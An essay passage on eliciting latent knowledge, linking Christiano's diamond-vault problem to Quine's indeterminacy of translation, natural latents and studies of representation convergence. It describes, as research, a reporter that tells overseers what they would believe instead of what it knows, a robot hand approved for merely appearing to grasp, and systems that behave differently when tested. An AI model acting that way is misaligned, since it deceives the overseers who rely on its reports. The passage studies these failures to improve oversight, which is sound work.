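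Christiano and colleagues looked for a training rule that favours the direct translator, and found a possible failure in each one they describe. One rule penalises complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor's model is large enough, translating from it could be even more complicated. Another rule penalises reporters that depend on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. This could fail if a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The reporter can then determine early that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has computed whether the robber takes it.

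### What followed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* recounts a 2017 experiment in which people made this kind of mistake. They watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they approved because they thought it had grasped it. The paper proposes treating the approval as a response to what the person believed she saw. The system would then learn that she likes grasping, not that she likes a hand in front of a ball.

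Inferring what she values requires knowing what she believes and in what terms. The paper shows that the system can use different features from hers, as long as each of hers is a weighted sum of its own and the sums also fit her beliefs about what she observes. For example, if the system counts one-euro coins and five-euro notes and she cares about money, her feature is the number of coins plus five times the number of notes. The system can then infer what she values, provided its own model has no ambiguity like the one with the boxes.

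The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes work in 2022 on an approach that would not translate the predictor's variables. The researchers would start with trusted cases in which the diamond really stays put, and look inside the predictor for an explanation of why it keeps appearing on camera. The explanation might be that light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case they would check whether the same explanation still holds. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of the video, the picture does not change but the explanation fails, even if the fake is a perfect atomic copy, because the original atoms did not stay where they were. The Center did not yet have a satisfactory definition of "explanation", and thought there was a good chance that nobody would be able to find the explanations in a real system.

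*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on training by feedback. Some evaluators judge every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it. With such an evaluator, a training method that has no preference among agents that perform perfectly in training may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe instead of what the agent itself believes. If the evaluator already makes mistakes during training, and an agent can learn to predict them, every agent that performs perfectly will report what the evaluator would believe.

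Because the proof assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, it shows that the human simulator can arise even when there is nothing to translate. The diamond's owner needs both a correct translation and a system that uses it to answer her, and Quine's argument bears only on the translation.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, each labelled with the evaluator's quality, and then asking it for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. Whether this would help with the diamond depends on how the model generalizes from the evaluators in its training to an ideal one. It might predict the judgement of someone who knows where the diamond is, or of someone who notices every detail of the video. These two evaluators would agree whenever the video reveals the theft.

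### What inspecting the models adds

Christiano and colleagues concluded that a solution would probably have to use something besides the reporter's answers, such as how it computes them. Quine's linguist has only behaviour to go on, and Quine thought that looking inside a speaker's head would not settle a translation, since two bilinguals could speak alike even if their nerves were arranged differently. An agent's world model, however, may be open to inspection, and de Blanc's method relies on this when it compares how hidden states change.

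Where the observations do not distinguish the variables, inspecting the models still helps if the variables behave differently inside them, but not if the models are symmetrical, as with the two boxes. A programmer who wrote the old model by hand may know which box a variable was supposed to stand for. This is a fact about the variable's history, and nobody could learn it from the model's predictions or internal structure.

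A learned model has no such notes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites a 2022 study in which Burns and colleagues found directions in language models' internal activity that carry information about truth, without anyone labelling the statements as true or false. This gives evidence about hidden variables beyond the models' outputs. But on statements that people can check, a direction that tracks truth looks the same as one that tracks what people believe, just as the two reporters look the same on simple cases.

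### Whether there is a fact of the matter

The predictions are only one kind of evidence about which bridge is right. Even if all the available evidence left that question open, Quine's stronger conclusion, that there is no fact about which bridge is right, would not follow. It needs the further premise that nothing besides the evidence could make a bridge right. Quine's reason for his version of this premise was that people can learn a language only from behaviour they can observe in one another. That reason does not extend to an agent whose programmer wrote its goal directly into its model.

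An example from Friedl and colleagues shows how much the two claims can differ. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed, and where it was, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. Suppose a rival theory had explained the same irregularities without a planet and matched every prediction then testable. There would still have been a fact about whether the planet existed. Johann Galle saw it in September 1846, about one degree from its calculated position.

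Quine could accept all this, since his "all possible observations" include those made with telescopes that nobody has built. An agent's predictions cover only the actions available to it, so they may leave open many facts that Quine would count as settled, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano and colleagues also expect that there is a correct reporter, and suggest that people who found the right correspondence might recognise it because everything would "click into place". Quine would reply that this shows only that the correspondence is convenient. But even a convenient correspondence is mistaken if it places the diamond in the vault when it is in a robber's pack.

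His stronger conclusion is more plausible for bridges that agree about every physical fact. For most goals, the choice between them will not matter, since if a diamond is in the vault then so is the present stage of a diamond. The surveyors on Poincaré's disc are an exception. Suppose a surveyor wants her rod to keep its length. On the account with rigid rods she can carry it anywhere, but on the account with shrinking rods she must keep it at a constant distance from the centre. She could not find out by measuring which to do.

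### Natural latents

The third premise would also fail for any hidden variable that had a counterpart in every other model that made the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell worked out which variables have this property. They call hidden variables "latents", the usual term in statistics. In their set-up, Alice and Bob each have a model that predicts two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. The models give the same probability to every combination of values but may use different hidden variables, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. (Λ is a capital lambda.) The theorem uses two conditions:

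- **Mediation.** Once the value λ of the hidden variable is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, so that P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = P(*x*₁ | λ) P(*x*₂ | λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each observable is enough by itself to determine the hidden variable, so that λ = *f*₁(*x*₁) = *f*₂(*x*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A hidden variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both meet the first condition. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he has chosen, if and only if hers also meets the second condition.

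Suppose a printer makes cards in pairs. The two cards in a pair are both red or both blue, with equal probability, and a separate coin toss for each card decides whether it bears a 1 or a 2. Alice's hidden variable is the colour of the ink. Bob's is the press, P, Q, R or S, that printed the pair.

| Bob's press | Alice's ink | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | red | red 1 or red 2 | red 1 or red 2 |
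| Q | red | red 1 or red 2 | red 1 or red 2 |
| R | blue | blue 1 or blue 2 | blue 1 or blue 2 |
| S | blue | blue 1 or blue 2 | blue 1 or blue 2 |

Ink meets both conditions. If we know that the ink was red, we learn nothing about the second card from the number on the first, and we can read the colour off either card. The press meets only the first condition, because no card shows whether P or Q printed it. Alice's variable is therefore a function of Bob's, but not vice versa. If Alice wants red ink, her goal means in Bob's model that press P or Q should print the cards. If Bob wants press P to print them, nothing in Alice's model corresponds to his goal.

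The same example shows why the theorem holds. Given any value of Bob's variable, the two cards are independent by the mediation condition, and so are their colours. If both colours were still possible, there would be some chance of drawing one red card and one blue, but the colours always match. Bob's value must therefore determine the colour. For the other direction, Bob can use the first card itself as his hidden variable, since it trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's variable must then be a function of the first card. Bob could equally use the second card, so Alice's variable must be a function of that card too, which is the redundancy condition.

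Exact cases like this are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two results nearly always agree, except when the bias is close to one half. Someone who has seen the second batch still lacks, on average, 0.058 bits of information about the result of the first, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. Direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but loose.

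Temperature is another of their examples, and it bears on de Blanc's agent, which wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature and then gave up classical physics for quantum physics. We can determine the temperature of a gas at equilibrium almost exactly from either of two well-separated parts. Once we know the temperature, the details of one part tell us almost nothing about those of the other. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about measurements on the two parts and accounts for how they are connected, the temperature will be nearly a function of that model's hidden variables, even if the model doesn't include atoms.

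By the redundancy condition, anyone can work out an exact natural latent from either observable. A goal defined on that latent is therefore also a goal about observations, which would carry over even without the guarantee. Suppose that two cameras film the diamond and a robber always fools both. The two videos then share a variable that meets the redundancy condition, but that variable is whether the diamond *appears* safe. The theorem is more useful if X₁ and X₂ are parts of the world that both models describe, such as the state of the pedestal at two different times. But then the agents must already agree on how to describe those parts, which is part of what a translator was supposed to find out.

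Many sets of observations, such as the reports of the two weather stations that agree nine times in ten, have no natural latent. Every combination of reports is possible, so nothing that varies can be worked out with certainty from each report alone. A constant would meet the redundancy condition, but it could not explain why the reports tend to agree.

### Recovering hidden variables from data

Without a natural latent, different hidden variables can explain the same reports. Suppose it rains on half of all days. In one model, each station is right 94.7 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In another, the valley station is always right and the hill station is right 90 per cent of the time. In both models, the stations agree nine times in ten. But when the valley station reports rain and the hill station reports dry weather, the chance that it is raining is 50 per cent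 in the first model and 100 per cent in the second. A farmer who wants rain would therefore value that day differently in the two models.

A third station can settle the matter. Suppose that it too agrees with the valley station nine times in ten. If all three stations are equally accurate, it will also agree with the hill station 90 per cent of the time, but if the valley station is perfect, it will agree with the hill station only 82 per cent of the time. In general, write *r* for twice the rate of agreement between two stations, minus one. If mistakes are independent and equally likely in wet and dry weather, the valley station's accuracy *a* satisfies

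(2*a* − 1)² = *r*(valley, hill) × *r*(valley, third) / *r*(hill, third)

This gives 94.7 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. Because of the square, swapping "rain" and "dry" gives another solution, so the data determine the hidden variable only up to that swap.

The psychologist Charles Spearman founded factor analysis on reasoning of this kind in 1904, when he explained the correlations between school marks and other tests by a single general ability. With two hidden abilities, a further ambiguity appears. Suppose that verbal ability V and numerical ability N are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then (V + N)/√2 and (V − N)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A model built on these two mixtures predicts the same scores as one built on V and N, and so do models built on infinitely many other pairs. A school that wants to raise V therefore cannot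 tell from the scores which of these quantities is V. In 1994 Pierre Comon showed that if the observations are weighted sums of independent hidden quantities, and at most one of those quantities follows a bell curve, the data determine the quantities except for their order and scale. Five years later Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that infinitely many solutions remain if the quantities can be mixed in any way.

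These results add to matched predictions an assumption about how hidden variables produce observations, and they depend heavily on it. One could always explain the three stations' reports with a hidden variable that has eight values, one for each combination of reports, and this model would predict everything the others do. The calculation of *a* excludes it only by assuming that there are two kinds of weather and that mistakes are independent. Quine's linguists do something similar when they prefer the simplest manual.

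Some statisticians have drawn a conclusion close to Quine's. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that latent variables "will never be anything beyond what has been specified in the model". For Everitt, saying that verbal ability is what certain tests have in common is only shorthand for the correlations between those tests. This view is reasonable for an ability that psychologists introduced to summarise test scores, but it would be strange for the diamond, which people knew about before any camera recorded it.

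Acting on the world can reveal more than predicting it. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent that chooses the best action however its environment changes must have learned what causes what there. Matching predictions in one unchanging environment requires less. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it cannot show how the goal carries over.

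*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that two hypotheses about what an AI system aims at may imply the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere. If the system behaves differently under test, more tests of the same kind will not distinguish the hypotheses. This problem is narrower than Quine's, since observations outside the tests would distinguish them.

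### Whether separately trained networks converge

Learners may settle on similar hidden variables even if nothing guarantees it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies and adults already divide up the world in much the same way. They also cite the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. A network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers that it computes on the way to its output. The hypothesis concerns whether different networks arrange things alike in these lists, even when one learned from pictures and the other from text.

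Two years later, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity tend to rise with the size of the networks, whether or not the networks have become more alike. They corrected for this by pairing the networks' lists at random, so that one network's list for a rabbit might go with the other's list for a teapot. Any similarity that remains after this shuffling is an artefact. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but the networks still matched in which things were close neighbours.

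The networks differed in how close they placed these neighbours. One network might put a hare at distance 1 from a rabbit and a squirrel at distance 2, with everything else beyond 10. Another might put the hare at 3, the squirrel at 3.1 and a cat at 3.2. The rabbit's two nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, but the distances are quite different. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) urges caution in interpreting this contrast, because the measures that survive the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in whether they cover near or distant things.

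These tests add evidence about the inside of the networks, which matching predictions do not. The remaining agreement makes it less likely that one network's variables will be completely foreign to another's, and it could help someone draft a first translation between them. It supports Wentworth and Lorell less strongly than the 2024 result seemed to. It also does not show that two networks draw the same boundaries, since English, Spanish and Chinese speakers largely agreed about which containers were similar but still named them differently. Networks may also agree because they learned from similar data by similar methods, as linguists with the same training might.

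Some concepts may have no good counterpart in another language. *Language Unalignability* (2026) uses a network's representations to compare concepts across languages, and calls a pair unalignable if every possible map between them violates at least one of two requirements by more than a set tolerance. Its candidates include honorifics, when the other language has few, and the Chinese concept *qing*, which has changed over some two thousand years. The paper places itself between Quine and those who think all languages share basic concepts, and claims that indeterminacy is concentrated in concepts like these. But Quine's worry was that several conflicting translations fit equally well, whereas an unalignable pair has no translation that fits well enough.

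Takahashi's "transformation loss" measures how far a single map falls short. It is the information that a representation carries about what the sender wanted to convey, minus the information that remains after the map:

ΔI = I(T; Y) − I(T̃; Y)

Here Y is what the sender wants to convey, T is the sender's representation and T̃ is the receiver's version of T. This is a sensible way to compare translations that lose different amounts, but it does not address Quine's problem, because each of the four one-to-one bridges has zero loss for a goal about which box one holds.
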